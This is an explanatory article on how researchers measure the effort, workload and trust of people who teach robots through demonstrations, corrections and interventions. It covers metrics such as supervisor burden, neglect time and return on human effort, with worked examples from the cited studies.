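# Measuring teacher effort, workload and trust in systems that learn from people

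## How people teach machines, and what task success leaves out

Robots and other AI systems can learn tasks from people who show them what to do, correct them or judge their actions. The person is the teacher, and the robot or program is the learner. A teacher has to know the task but does not need to know robotics. Engineers train language models in a similar way, by having people rate or compare a model's answers, but most of the research on teachers' effort and workload comes from robotics.

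Researchers usually score the outcome by task success, the share of attempts in which the learner reaches the task's goal. This is a sensible first measure for any robot, but it describes only the learner. Two robots with the same score may have required very different things from their teachers, and those teachers may disagree about what the robots can safely do. Separate measures cover the effort that teaching takes, the workload it imposes, and the trust the teacher develops in the learner.

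### Four ways to teach a robot to carry a mug

A household robot arm mounted on a table might have to learn to carry a mug of coffee from one end of the table to the other. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people taught a real robot arm a task of this kind with four requirements: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from a laptop, and keep away from people.

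Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, sort the input a teacher can give into four main types. The most familiar is the demonstration. The teacher moves the robot's arm along a good path by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steers it from a distance with a joystick, while the robot records which action went with which situation. Demonstrations are concrete and often come naturally to people, but the teacher must be able to do the task well through the robot's body and meet every requirement at once, which is difficult. As Merker and colleagues point out, a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot then cannot determine from the recordings whether the distance was unimportant or the teacher had no attention left for it.

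A teacher can correct a machine when it makes a mistake, for example by pushing a robot arm outwards when it swings a mug too near a laptop. Corrections suit small adjustments, but the teacher has to spot the error first, and each correction covers only a fragment of the task.

A teacher can rate what the robot has just done by pressing "good" or "bad", or by giving a number. Baraka and colleagues call this an evaluation. This is simple for the teacher, but a bad rating for spilling gives the robot no information about what to do instead. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, add that a single mistaken bad rating can take many more ratings to undo.

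In a ranking, the robot shows several attempts and the teacher puts them in order of quality. A ranking of only two attempts is called a preference query. The teacher doesn't need a fixed scale or any skill with the robot's arm, and an answer may carry only one bit of information. But if both attempts spill the coffee, the teacher still marks one as better, and the robot has to infer which part of that attempt made the difference.

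Celemin and colleagues see a trade-off across all of these methods. Relative feedback, such as a preference or a nudge in the right direction, takes less mental effort than absolute feedback, such as a demonstration of exactly the right action. But it also carries less information, so the learner may need much more of it. Counting inputs is therefore not enough to tell whether a teacher who gave many easy ones had less work than a teacher who gave a few demanding ones.

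### The teaching loop, and who decides when to step in

In the simplest form of learning from demonstrations, the teacher records all the demonstrations in advance and gives no further help. A well-known weakness of this method is that the learner's small errors lead it into situations the teacher never recorded, where it has nothing to imitate. For example, if a robot tilts a mug further than the teacher ever did, no demonstration shows what to do next.

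Interactive teaching deals with this by keeping the teacher present while the learner acts. The learner tries the task, the teacher responds, and the learner updates its behaviour and tries again until the teacher is satisfied or progress stops. Celemin and colleagues represent the teacher's response at each time step *t* with two values, *h*ₜ for the content of the feedback and *g*ₜ, which is 1 if the teacher gave any feedback at that step and 0 if not. Adding up *g*ₜ over a session gives the number of steps at which the teacher responded, which is one of the simplest measures of teacher effort. This sum doesn't include the effort of watching, so it is zero if the teacher watches closely for an hour and finds nothing to correct.

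An intervention is a period in which the teacher takes over control, and how much the teacher must watch depends on who decides when one starts. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe the human-gated version, in which the teacher decides. At each step, the robot selects an action, and the teacher considers the situation and the action before deciding whether to step in. If the teacher steps in, the teacher's action moves the robot and is added to the training data. Otherwise, the robot carries out its own action. The teacher therefore has to monitor the whole of training and be ready to act at once.

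In the robot-gated version, the robot needs a rule for calling the teacher and another for taking control back. A common rule for taking control back ends the intervention when the squared difference between the teacher's action and the one the robot would have chosen falls below a set threshold. Rules for calling vary more. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot calls when a situation is novel, meaning far from anything the teacher has shown it, or risky, meaning that it estimates a low chance of finishing the task from there. For the mug robot, a laptop in a new place would be novel, while a narrow gap between the laptop and somebody's elbow could be risky even on the hundredth trip.

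The teacher is free to do something else between requests for help, but each request is an interruption. How much these interruptions burden the teacher depends on the rule the system uses to decide when to ask. Cai and colleagues note that a robot with a fixed threshold for uncertainty will keep asking for help with things it already does well. In hybrid systems, either side can start an exchange.

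### Equal success, unequal cost

A robot's success rate does not show how much effort its owner spent teaching it. Two robots might each deliver a mug of coffee without a spill in 90 per cent of attempts. The first robot's owner guided its arm through six demonstrations, pushed it away from the laptop twice, and was done in ten minutes. The second robot's owner spent an afternoon standing at the table, watched every trip, caught the arm whenever it began to tip, and dragged it back on course forty times.

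Hoque and colleagues found a milder case of the same thing with real people. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder, using four methods in turn. The robots completed an average of 5.1 threadings per session under both HG-DAgger, a human-gated method, and LazyDAgger, a robot-gated one. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots continuously, whereas with LazyDAgger they played a card-matching game until a chime alerted them. HG-DAgger took an average of 533 seconds of active control, against 415 for LazyDAgger, and participants rated it more mentally demanding and frustrating. Yet it involved slightly fewer human actions, 198 against 220, so counting only actions would have made it seem less demanding than LazyDAgger.

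The sample was small, and the human-gated sessions did not include the card game, so the ratings compare two whole working arrangements and cannot isolate the effect of who decides when the person intervenes. Letting the robot decide does not guarantee that the work is easier. People found SafeDAgger, another robot-gated method in the study, mentally demanding and frustrating too. It interrupted them about 22 times per session, compared with 10 for LazyDAgger.

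The same number of demonstrations from a teacher can also produce robots that perform very differently. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, generated sets of thirty scripted demonstrations in simulation, all of which completed a grasping task. When the path, gripper angle and timing stayed consistent across a set, the resulting robots succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts. When any one of the three varied, success fell to 10 per cent or less. A teacher might therefore not be able to tell from thirty successful demonstrations how well the robot will perform.

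### Effort, workload and trust

Effort is what the teacher puts into teaching, and researchers measure it by inputs, time, interruptions or physical force. Workload is how much of the teacher's mental and physical capacity the teaching uses. Trust is the teacher's willingness to rely on the learner when a failure would matter, for instance by letting it carry hot coffee past a guest. The three are easy to confuse, and the example of the mug robot helps to distinguish them.

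Suppose a robot needs forty ratings from its owner, where an earlier model needed twenty. The owner gives each rating with a single tap, over two quiet mornings instead of one. The owner's effort has doubled, but neither morning was more taxing than before. If the finished robot is as good as the earlier model, the owner has no reason to trust it more or less.

Suppose the owner makes ten short corrections in an empty kitchen and, on another day, ten equally short ones while visitors move around the table. On the second day the owner has to track the tilt of the mug, the laptop and the people at the same time. The second session is far more tiring, even though the inputs, time and force are the same and the owner may have the same opinion of the robot afterward. To detect this kind of difference, researchers usually ask the teacher. The standard instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire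 with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

Trust can change even when no teaching is going on. If a robot drops a mug three days after its owner finishes teaching it, the owner may trust it less, though the effort and workload of teaching have not changed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot during construction-style tasks at the outset, after the robot succeeded, after a scripted failure, after an apology from the robot and after a short period of reflection. Trust rose quickly with success and dropped sharply with failure. The apology won back lost trust without improving the robot's performance, and did so more fully in a delivery task than in an information-gathering one.

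That last result is a reason to want calibrated trust, which matches what the learner can do, rather than simply more trust. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned.

Effort, workload and trust are often correlated in practice. Long sessions tire people, and they put little trust in a robot that constantly needs their help. But cases like those above are exceptions, so a study that measures only one of the three cannot safely infer the others.

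Researchers use two basic designs to compare teaching methods on any of these measures. In a within-participant study, every participant tries every method. Merker and colleagues, for example, had twelve people teach the robot after three different kinds of request, in a balanced order so that practice and fatigue would not favour one of them. In a between-participant study, each participant tries only one method. Sun and colleagues gave ten novices teaching practice with visual guidance in a headset, and ten others the same amount of practice without it. A within-participant design would have suited this study poorly, since people cannot unlearn a skill before the next condition. After training, with the guidance switched off, the first group's robots succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts on the practised task, up from 14 per cent, while the second group's went from 17 to 15 per cent. Every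 participant gave thirty demonstrations for each robot.

### Where the measures came from

Several of these measures come from human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work together, and are older than the current methods of robot learning. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, submitted to a 2004 conference, Fong, Kaber and colleagues complained that research groups used measures fitted to their own applications and so could not compare results. In one widely used test arena for search-and-rescue robots, teams were scored on victims found minus penalties, with no emphasis on whether the human or the robot had done the work.

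Fong and colleagues' list of measures for robots that navigate included the number of operator interventions per unit of time and the ratio of operator time to robot time. If an operator spends five minutes entering a plan and the robot then drives successfully for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. They also included fan-out, the number of similar robots one person can control effectively. For teaching, the list looks dated partly because it puts interventions and time ratios under a single heading, "effort, or workload", as though they were one quantity. It also deals mainly with operators, who get the robot through its current job, whereas a teacher's input changes how the robot will do future jobs as well.

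Robot learning researchers were slow to study the people who teach the robots. In 2012, Toris, Suay and Chernova wrote in *A practical comparison of three robot learning from demonstration algorithms* that existing evaluations had focused "exclusively on algorithmic performance" and ignored usability, especially for people new to robots. They had non-experts try the algorithms instead. Ten years later, a survey by Celemin and colleagues listed success rate as a measure of the robot, and the number of interventions, interaction time, cognitive load and trust as measures of the human.

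Baraka and colleagues go a step further and treat the teacher's experience as part of what makes a learning robot good. They name twelve properties that such a system should generally have. Six concern the learning itself:

- sample efficiency, or learning from little data
- robustness to noisy input
- coverage of a wide range of skills
- solution quality
- convergence within a reasonable time
- adaptation when the teaching changes

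The remaining six concern the person:

- low task load, both mental and physical
- intuitiveness
- low ambiguity about what the teacher should do
- interpretability of what the robot is doing and why
- personalizability
- a design that motivates people to keep teaching

The authors include low task load because users may not be willing to teach without it. They base the list on their own research experience, give no units or thresholds, and say that the field lacks standard metrics. Some of the properties can also conflict. For example, a robot that learns from a few very demanding inputs is sample-efficient but imposes a high task load.

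## Counting the teacher's effort: inputs, time, interruptions and force

The most direct way to measure teacher effort is to log what the teacher does and add it up. This needs no questionnaire, and the totals are in units such as demonstrations, seconds, interruptions or newton-metres. But each unit captures only part of the effort, so a teaching method can score low on one and high on another.

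### Inputs and time

The simplest measure of effort is the number of inputs, but inputs of the same kind can take different amounts of time. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) began each of three real-robot tasks with 100 demonstrations. The median demonstration took about 10 seconds for placing a nut on a peg and about 19 seconds for pressing a rope into two clips. The 100 demonstrations therefore took roughly 17 minutes of steering for the nut task and 31 for the rope task. A count of preference queries also leaves out the time the teacher spends watching the two behaviours before choosing.

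Active teaching time is the time the teacher spends giving input. It allows for differences in the size of inputs, but teachers usually have to be present for much longer. They set up the objects and put them back after each attempt (setup and reset time), watch the learner in case it needs help (monitoring time), and may also have to stand by when there is nothing to watch or do (waiting time). In *Practice Is Not Free*, a small study of a home-built arm practising on its own, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) found that the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and checking whether the last attempt had worked. Anyone who stayed next to the arm would have spent that time waiting.

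Whether to count monitoring as effort depends partly on what the teacher would otherwise be doing. Ankile and colleagues point out that supervision is less of a burden when an operator already has to oversee a robot doing real work, because the training data are then a by-product. If the teacher would rather be cooking dinner in another room, the whole time spent watching counts as effort.

### How long a robot can work alone

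Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measures for this demand on a person's attention. They start from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. One example is a robot that drives in the compass direction its user sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits.

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, *IE*, is roughly the time the user needs to get it going again. Robot attention demand, *RAD*, is the share of the user's time that the robot takes up:

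*RAD* = *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*)

The rest of the user's time, 1 − *RAD*, is free time. Fan-out, the number of such robots one person can run at once, is 1 / *RAD*. If a robot needs one minute of instruction and then works alone for four, its attention demand is 0.2, its user is free 80 per cent of the time, and its fan-out is 5. If the user has to steer the robot continuously with a joystick, neglect time is close to zero, and attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1.

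Researchers can measure neglect time by putting the robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it makes progress. They can also time real users, from one instruction until the robot loses effectiveness or the user steps in again. This second measurement depends on the user as well as the robot. Some users step in because they see a dead end before the robot detects it. Others step in sooner because they don't trust the robot, which shortens the neglect time even though the robot has not changed.

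Interaction effort is harder to observe because most of it is mental. A person running several robots has to choose which one to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest calculating interaction effort from a measured fan-out, *FO*, with *IE* = *NT* / (*FO* − 1). If a robot works alone for four minutes at a time and a user can manage three of them, interaction effort is two minutes, even if the user spends only one of those minutes at the controls.

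Researchers can find the fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or by giving the user more robots than anyone could manage and counting how many are working effectively on average. The task can limit either figure. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot doesn't help, however easy it is to run.

These measures can also improve when the robot performs worse. If the robot that works alone for four minutes drove at half the speed, its neglect time would double to eight minutes and its fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but every trip would take twice as long. Olsen and Goodrich recognise this and treat neglect time as one measure among several. They also point out that a very autonomous robot may need extensive reprogramming to improve it, which is a form of interaction too. Similarly, a teacher puts in effort now so that the robot will need less attention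 later, but the finished robot's attention demand excludes that earlier effort.

### What an interruption costs

Attention demand is a ratio, so it is 0.2 both for a robot that needs one minute in every five and for one that needs one hour in every five. But the first robot interrupts a teacher who is trying to do something else far more often, and each time the teacher has to stop, go to the robot and work out what is happening.

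Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a price on this. Their supervisor burden, *B*, is the time a person can expect to lose in one episode, meaning one attempt at the task:

*B* = *L* × *C* + *D*

The burden is *L* × *C* + *D*, where *C* is the number of times control switches between robot and person, in either direction, *L* (the latency) is the time lost in each switch, and *D* is the number of actions the person takes. Burden is measured in timesteps, and each action takes one timestep. A person who takes over ten times for two actions each goes through 20 switches and has a burden of 20*L* + 20. A person who takes over twice for ten actions each performs the same number of actions but has a burden of only 4*L* + 20. If each switch takes five timesteps, the burdens are 120 and 40 timesteps.

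LazyDAgger modifies the older SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger calls the person when it predicts that the robot's next action would differ too much from the person's, and returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference drops below the same threshold. In practice, control switched frequently. LazyDAgger returns control only when the actual difference falls below a lower threshold, which makes interventions fewer but longer.

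Longer interventions can involve more actions, so the LazyDAgger paper also reports a cutoff latency, the value of *L* above which LazyDAgger imposes less burden than SafeDAgger. In ten trials of smoothing and folding cloth with a real robot, SafeDAgger involved 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger involved 21 switches and 43 actions. LazyDAgger saved 32 switches and added nine actions, so it imposed less burden if each switch took more than 9/32 of a timestep, or about 0.28. The cutoff ranged from 0 to 7.6 timesteps for three simulated legged robots, but a program acted as the supervisor in those simulations, so nobody lost time in switching.

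For ThriftyDAgger, which followed, Hoque and colleagues rewrote the formula. Every intervention normally involves one switch to the person and one switch back, so they counted interventions and let *L* cover both switches. If *I* is the average number of actions in an intervention, each intervention costs *L* + *I* timesteps. With *C* interventions per episode, the burden is:

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*) = *CL* + *CI*

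*CI* is the total number of human actions per episode. A method's burden is therefore its number of interventions times *L*, plus its total human actions. For the same person and robot, *L* is about twice as large here as in the LazyDAgger formula, so the cutoffs from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### The formula applied to peg insertion

The ThriftyDAgger experiments also used the ring-threading task, a kind of peg insertion, with a single simulated arm. During interventions, a person steered the arm with a keyboard. All four interactive methods started from the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 timesteps. In the table below, interventions and actions are averages per successful training episode, and the burden figures are calculated from these averages. The last column shows how often the trained robot succeeded without help.

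| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Burden if *L* = 5 | Burden if *L* = 20 | Burden if *L* = 60 | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 39 | 98 | 253 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 21 | 42 | 101 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 28 | 50 | 110 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 48 | 61 | 96 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger rarely interrupts, but each interruption keeps the person in control for about 50 actions, so it is the most burdensome of the four when switching is quick. Its burden equals SafeDAgger's at a switching latency *L* of about 8 timesteps, where 0.88*L* + 43.6 = 3.89*L* + 19.8, and equals LazyDAgger's at about 52 timesteps. LazyDAgger is less burdensome than SafeDAgger at any latency because it requires fewer interventions and fewer actions.

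The authors left *L* open, but participants in their user study took two to three seconds per action, which gives a rough idea of scale. At that rate, eight timesteps would take 16 to 24 seconds, and 52 would take around two minutes. A person already at the keyboard could probably switch within a few seconds, but someone coming from another room might not.

The figure of 52 is also uncertain because it rests on a difference of 0.58 interventions per episode, while the number of interventions typically varied by about one between episodes of the same method. The averages cover only successful episodes, so that failed attempts running to the time limit would not distort the comparison, but this leaves out the work people did during failed attempts. LazyDAgger succeeded in 37 of 67 training episodes, and ThriftyDAgger in 76 of 86.

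Over all training episodes, LazyDAgger involved 82 interventions and 996 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger involved 84 interventions and 4,153 actions. On these totals, ThriftyDAgger is more burdensome however much burden each switch adds, so there is no break-even point. SafeDAgger had 334 interventions and 1,540 actions, and the break-even point between it and ThriftyDAgger moves only from about 8 timesteps to about 10. ThriftyDAgger produced a better robot, but deciding whether that justified the extra actions requires a ratio of results to effort, such as return on human effort (ROHE).

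The formula also understates HG-DAgger's burden because it leaves out the constant watching that a human-gated method requires. In an average successful episode, the person acted for 20.3 timesteps and the robot for 97.1. If each timestep of watching counted as a quarter of a timestep of acting, HG-DAgger would be more burdensome than ThriftyDAgger even with instant switches.

The formula also leaves out the 30 initial demonstrations. They contained 2,687 actions, more than the person performed during all of interactive training with any method except ThriftyDAgger.

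### Force as a measure of effort

Timesteps and switches suit a teacher at a keyboard. When a teacher corrects a robot by pushing its arm, researchers can also measure how hard the teacher pushes. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, calculated effort as:

effort = Σₜ ‖*u*ₜ‖₁

Here *u*ₜ is the set of torques, or turning forces, that the person's push produces at the robot's joints at time *t*. The formula adds up their sizes across all the joints and then over the whole task. The researchers also recorded the total time the person was in contact with the robot.

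Ten people corrected a robot arm that, depending on the task, tilted the cup it was carrying, held it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired motion and asked them to achieve it with as little intervention as possible. In one condition, the robot learned from each push and replanned the rest of its path. In the other, it gave way to the push and then returned to its original path. People applied significantly less total torque, and pushed for less time, when the robot learned.

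However, the force a person applies can be low even when the robot has learned nothing. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) tested a robot that bent its planned path in the direction of a push but did not work out what the person wanted more generally. Average torque was 2.25 newton-metres, compared with 4.64 for a robot that only gave way, and the share of time in contact was 21 per cent, compared with 58.

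The force a person needs also depends on the arm's stiffness, which engineers set. Robots of this kind usually pull themselves back towards their planned path, and they pull harder the further a person pushes them from it. A softer setting would reduce the force needed, whether or not the robot learned. Totals from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because a robot that records torque twice as often will produce roughly twice the sum for the same push unless the researchers correct for it.

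Force can also stay the same when teaching has become easier in other ways. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studied accidental corrections, such as tilting the cup while pushing a robot's arm down towards the table. One version of the robot learned from every aspect of the push, and another learned only from the aspect that had changed most. Twelve people taught both versions, and neither force nor interaction time differed significantly.

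But the version that learned one thing at a time made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having less to undo. It also learned the task better when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately than the other version did. Total force doesn't distinguish pushes that teach something new from those that correct an earlier misunderstanding.

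### How recent studies report effort

The DAgger methods described above are now historical, although researchers still use HG-DAgger as a baseline. Newer systems use different learning methods, and some improve large pretrained models instead of training a robot from scratch, but the units for measuring effort have changed less.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) counts interventions and reports the share of training steps under human control. Its method treats a person's takeovers as hints about what the robot should explore, rather than as perfect examples to copy. With a real arm, the paper reports 10 to 50 per cent higher success than competing methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised the training on these tasks, so the reduction in effort may differ for other teachers.

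Their own study of how people intervene shows how much these figures can leave out. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks for about 200,000 steps in total, and they intervened in roughly 40,000 of them. During the other four-fifths, they were still supervising while the robot acted on its own. They tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single bad action, so they had been watching for some time before the intervention that the researchers counted.

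Ankile and colleagues set their budget in supervised episodes, usually 50 or 100 per round of training. Their method, Mulligan, starts many of these episodes from the exact object positions where the robot has just failed. An episode budget covers more of the operator's work than a count of interventions, because the operator places the objects and watches the robot in every episode. But an episode in which the operator only watches counts the same as one in which they do most of the task.

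The budget also excludes the 50 further episodes in each round that test the robot without intervention, although somebody has to place the objects for these too. Mulligan uses the failures from these tests to choose where to start next. Leaving the tests out understates the total effort more than it distorts the comparison, since the researchers tested the competing method in the same way.

Ankile and colleagues measure the operator's burden separately, as the share of recorded frames under human control. In the task of placing a nut on a peg, this share was similar for Mulligan and for HG-DAgger with ordinary starting positions. Mulligan, combined with a system for choosing among the robot's possible actions, ended with a success rate 10 percentage points higher. After some large mistakes, the operator put the objects back and demonstrated the whole task. These demonstrations count towards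 the episode budget but not towards the reported burden.

Such omissions matter because the operator still does a lot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) states that systems that learn from interventions generally leave monitoring, timing and correction to the operator. It proposes giving these jobs to a software agent, with human takeover as a safety backstop. Counting only takeovers would then show a large reduction in effort, but the actual reduction would depend on whether a person still had to stand by and watch.

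Telrandhe and Sharma keep a fuller record. For every attempt, they log the time taken, how far the robot's joints moved and how many times a person intervened. They log the person's time separately. Their robot arm moved a cube into a tray and back again, so that each successful attempt set up the next one. They compared a rule that called for help only when the cube was out of reach with one that also called for help after two failures in a row. The robot's skills stayed fixed throughout.

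A person intervened five times under the simpler rule and six times under the other, but the average intervention took about 17 seconds under the simpler rule and 36 under the other. Human time per success was 2.3 seconds under the simpler rule and 10.4 under the other. Any formula that counts every interruption equally misses such differences in duration, which can be large: a reset requested by the robot took 8.8 seconds, while a single repair took 130.

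In the ledger, setup at the start of a session accounted for 2.5 of the 10.4 seconds, cubes knocked out of reach for 7.1, and the extra calls for help for only 0.8. Three sessions under one rule and two under the other are too few to determine which rule is better, but most of the difference in human time did not come from the rules themselves.

Telrandhe and Sharma propose that a robot deciding what to practise should consider robot time, joint movement and interruptions, with the operator setting how much each one counts. A busy operator could then give interruptions more weight than someone standing nearby would. They have not yet run this system on the real arm. Their count starts after the robot is trained, so it leaves out the 119 demonstrations that taught it to move the cube in both directions.

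## Task results per unit of teacher effort

A teaching method that halves the teacher's effort is an improvement only if the robot still learns the task, so researchers need ways to consider results and effort together. They can divide the result by the effort, compare success at a fixed amount of effort, compare the effort needed to reach a fixed level of success, or plot success against effort. These approaches can rank the same methods differently.

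### Four ways to combine success and effort

*FOMI* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. It trained the same pretrained robot model on two kinds of demonstration. People either steered the robot from a distance (teleoperation) or recorded the task with a special interface and no robot. They collected an average of 8.4 demonstrations every ten minutes by teleoperation and 17.8 without the robot. The minutes and ratios in the table are calculated from these rates.

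| Demonstrations per task | Minutes of collection | Success | Points of success per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 teleoperated | 30 | 70.5% | 2.4 |
| 25 robot-free | 14 | 42.0% | 3.0 |
| 50 robot-free | 28 | 59.1% | 2.1 |
| 100 robot-free | 56 | 78.4% | 1.4 |

With 25 demonstrations of each kind, teleoperation's success rate is 28.5 percentage points higher than that of robot-free collection. With about half an hour of collection time for each, the gap is 11 points. Reaching 70 per cent success takes about 30 minutes with teleoperation and about 45 with robot-free collection, assuming that success with the latter rises steadily between 50 and 100 demonstrations. Collecting 25 robot-free demonstrations gives the highest ratio of success to teacher time, but the resulting robot succeeds less than half the time.

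Early demonstrations usually improve a robot more than later ones do, so success per minute tends to fall as teaching continues, and a teacher who stops early gets a high score. Plotting success against teaching time avoids this problem but requires several training runs for each method. With only one point for teleoperation, readers cannot tell whether its curve would cross the other method's.

### Return on human effort

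Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a ratio for fleets of robots. In their setting, many robots carry out the same learned behaviour in separate workspaces, and a few people step in when a robot needs help. Whatever the robots learn from an intervention goes to the whole fleet. The return on human effort is:

ROHE = (*M* / *N*) × Σₜ *r*ₜ / (1 + Σₜ *h*ₜ)

*M* is the number of people and *N* the number of robots. At timestep *t*, *r*ₜ is the robots' total reward and *h*ₜ is the number of people helping a robot. The sum of *h*ₜ over all timesteps is the total human time. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The full definition averages this quantity over the runs that a given rule for assigning people to robots would produce.

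Apart from the 1, the formula is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person. The reward includes tasks that a robot completes while a person steers it. In most of the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1.

The researchers tested rules for assigning supervisors to robots in simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were also programs, over 10,000 timesteps. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their new rule sent help first to robots that had fallen or dropped the cube, then to those uncertain what to do, and then to those at risk of failing. Early in training, it left fallen robots down so that supervisors could spend their time demonstrating. This rule achieved up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the alternatives. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, it was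 only slightly ahead.

A high ROHE during teaching does not guarantee the best robots afterwards. When the fleets ran for another 10,000 timesteps without supervisors steering them, the new rule's robots did best or tied for best at both walking tasks. In the cube task, they completed about 6,030 turns, compared with about 7,360 for robots that had received help at random, even though the new rule had the higher ROHE during training.

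### When the fleet that achieves less wins

For example, two fleets might each have 100 robots and 10 people, so the ratio of people to robots, *M* / *N*, is 0.1. Fleet A earns a reward of 10,000 with 1,000 timesteps of human help, so its ROHE is 0.1 × 10,000 / 1,001, or about 1.0. Fleet B earns 4,000 with 100 timesteps, so its ROHE is 0.1 × 4,000 / 101, or about 4.0. Fleet B has the higher ROHE although it earns less than half the reward.

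That ranking is right if human time is scarce and robots are plentiful, because the 1,000 timesteps of human time that fleet A uses could support ten fleets like B, which would complete 40,000 tasks between them. It is also right if 4,000 completed tasks are enough.

The ranking is wrong for a warehouse that has only 100 robots and 10,000 parcels to move. Ten fleets like B would need 900 more robots, and the human time that fleet B saves does not move the remaining 6,000 parcels. The manager has to decide whether to use another 900 timesteps of human time, each of which would move about 6.7 more parcels. Fleet A is the better choice if moving 6.7 parcels is worth more than one timestep of a person's time. ROHE cannot settle this because it does not include the value of a parcel or of a person's time.

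The 1 in the formula also makes the score depend on the unit of time. Hoque and colleagues counted human time in hundreds of timesteps in their experiments. In that unit, fleet A scores 90.9 and fleet B scores 200, so B's score is just over twice A's instead of about four times. Changing the unit can also reverse the ranking. A fleet that earned 1,500 with 100 timesteps of help would beat fleet A by 1.5 to 1.0 if the unit were single timesteps, but lose by 75 to 90.9 if it were hundreds.

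Ratios of task results to human time are unreliable when the human time is very small, whatever unit is used. In one of the cube-turning experiments, a rule that considered only the robots' uncertainty had the highest ROHE early on, even though its robots had completed very few tasks. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to "erratic ratio calculations" when the human time is tiny.

The experiments also varied team size from 1 to 50 people. In the two walking tasks, a team of 10 had the highest ROHE, but larger teams completed more tasks. Results differed little between teams of 25 and 50.

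ROHE also does not count the recorded actions used for the robots' initial training. Its underlying model assumes that a person can move from one robot to another instantly, so ROHE, unlike supervisor burden, has no term for switching.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) used ROHE to compare two methods of learning from people who do the same task differently. Two people, one who preferred to go clockwise and one who preferred anticlockwise, helped four real robot arms push a block around an obstacle. The new method scored 0.71, about 5.5 times the older method's 0.13. The paper calls this 4.5 times higher because it counts only the increase. Completed tasks rose from 7 to 36, or about 5.1 times, so almost all of the gain came from better results rather than less human time, which the ratio alone does not show.

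ROHE also depends on how the reward is defined. In a simulated cube-stacking test in the same paper, ROHE was calculated from a reward that the robots could earn without finishing a stack. A version that assigned help at random stacked no cubes but had an ROHE of 1.66, while another method stacked seven and scored 2.30.

### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Researchers can avoid these problems by holding either effort or success constant. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) did both. It compared two ways of teaching a simulated robot its goal. Usually, the teacher picks the better of two images of the robot. With the new method, the teacher sees a map of 2,000 images with similar ones close together, draws loops around groups of them and ranks the groups, so a single ranking yields many pairwise comparisons.

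With the same labelling time, group ranking produced much better behaviour in moving an arm to a target and in getting a two-legged robot to stand on its head. In curling a swimming robot into a horseshoe, both methods quickly came close to the best possible behaviour.

The fixed target was the best level that pairwise comparison reached. In the arm task, pairwise comparison took 3,345 seconds of labelling to reach it and group ranking took 1,330, making group ranking about 2.5 times as fast. In the headstand task, pairwise comparison took 12,489 seconds and group ranking took 1,800, making group ranking about 7 times as fast.

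Most of these times are estimates, because programs gave most of the answers. For group ranking, the researchers used the average from a small number of rounds in which a person timed themselves. For each pairwise comparison, they assumed three seconds, a figure from earlier work with video clips. People can probably compare two still images faster, and at about 1.2 seconds per comparison, group ranking's advantage in the arm task would disappear. In the headstand task, people would have to make more than two comparisons a second to erase the advantage, so that result depends much less on the assumed time.

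The measured speed-up also depends on the target. A method usually improves more slowly as it nears its best level, so it can reach a slightly lower target much sooner. Setting the target at the slower method's peak therefore tends to make the speed-up look large.

Studies of image segmentation, in which people teach a program to divide images into regions, have used the same two designs with real teachers. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In an experiment with a tool called Crayons, ten people taught a program to pick out skin by painting examples and correcting its mistakes. They reached 97.5 per cent agreement with the reference in three to four minutes on average with one learning algorithm, and in more than ten minutes with another. The algorithm that was quicker overall took longer to update after each correction, so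 timing single corrections would have made it look slower.

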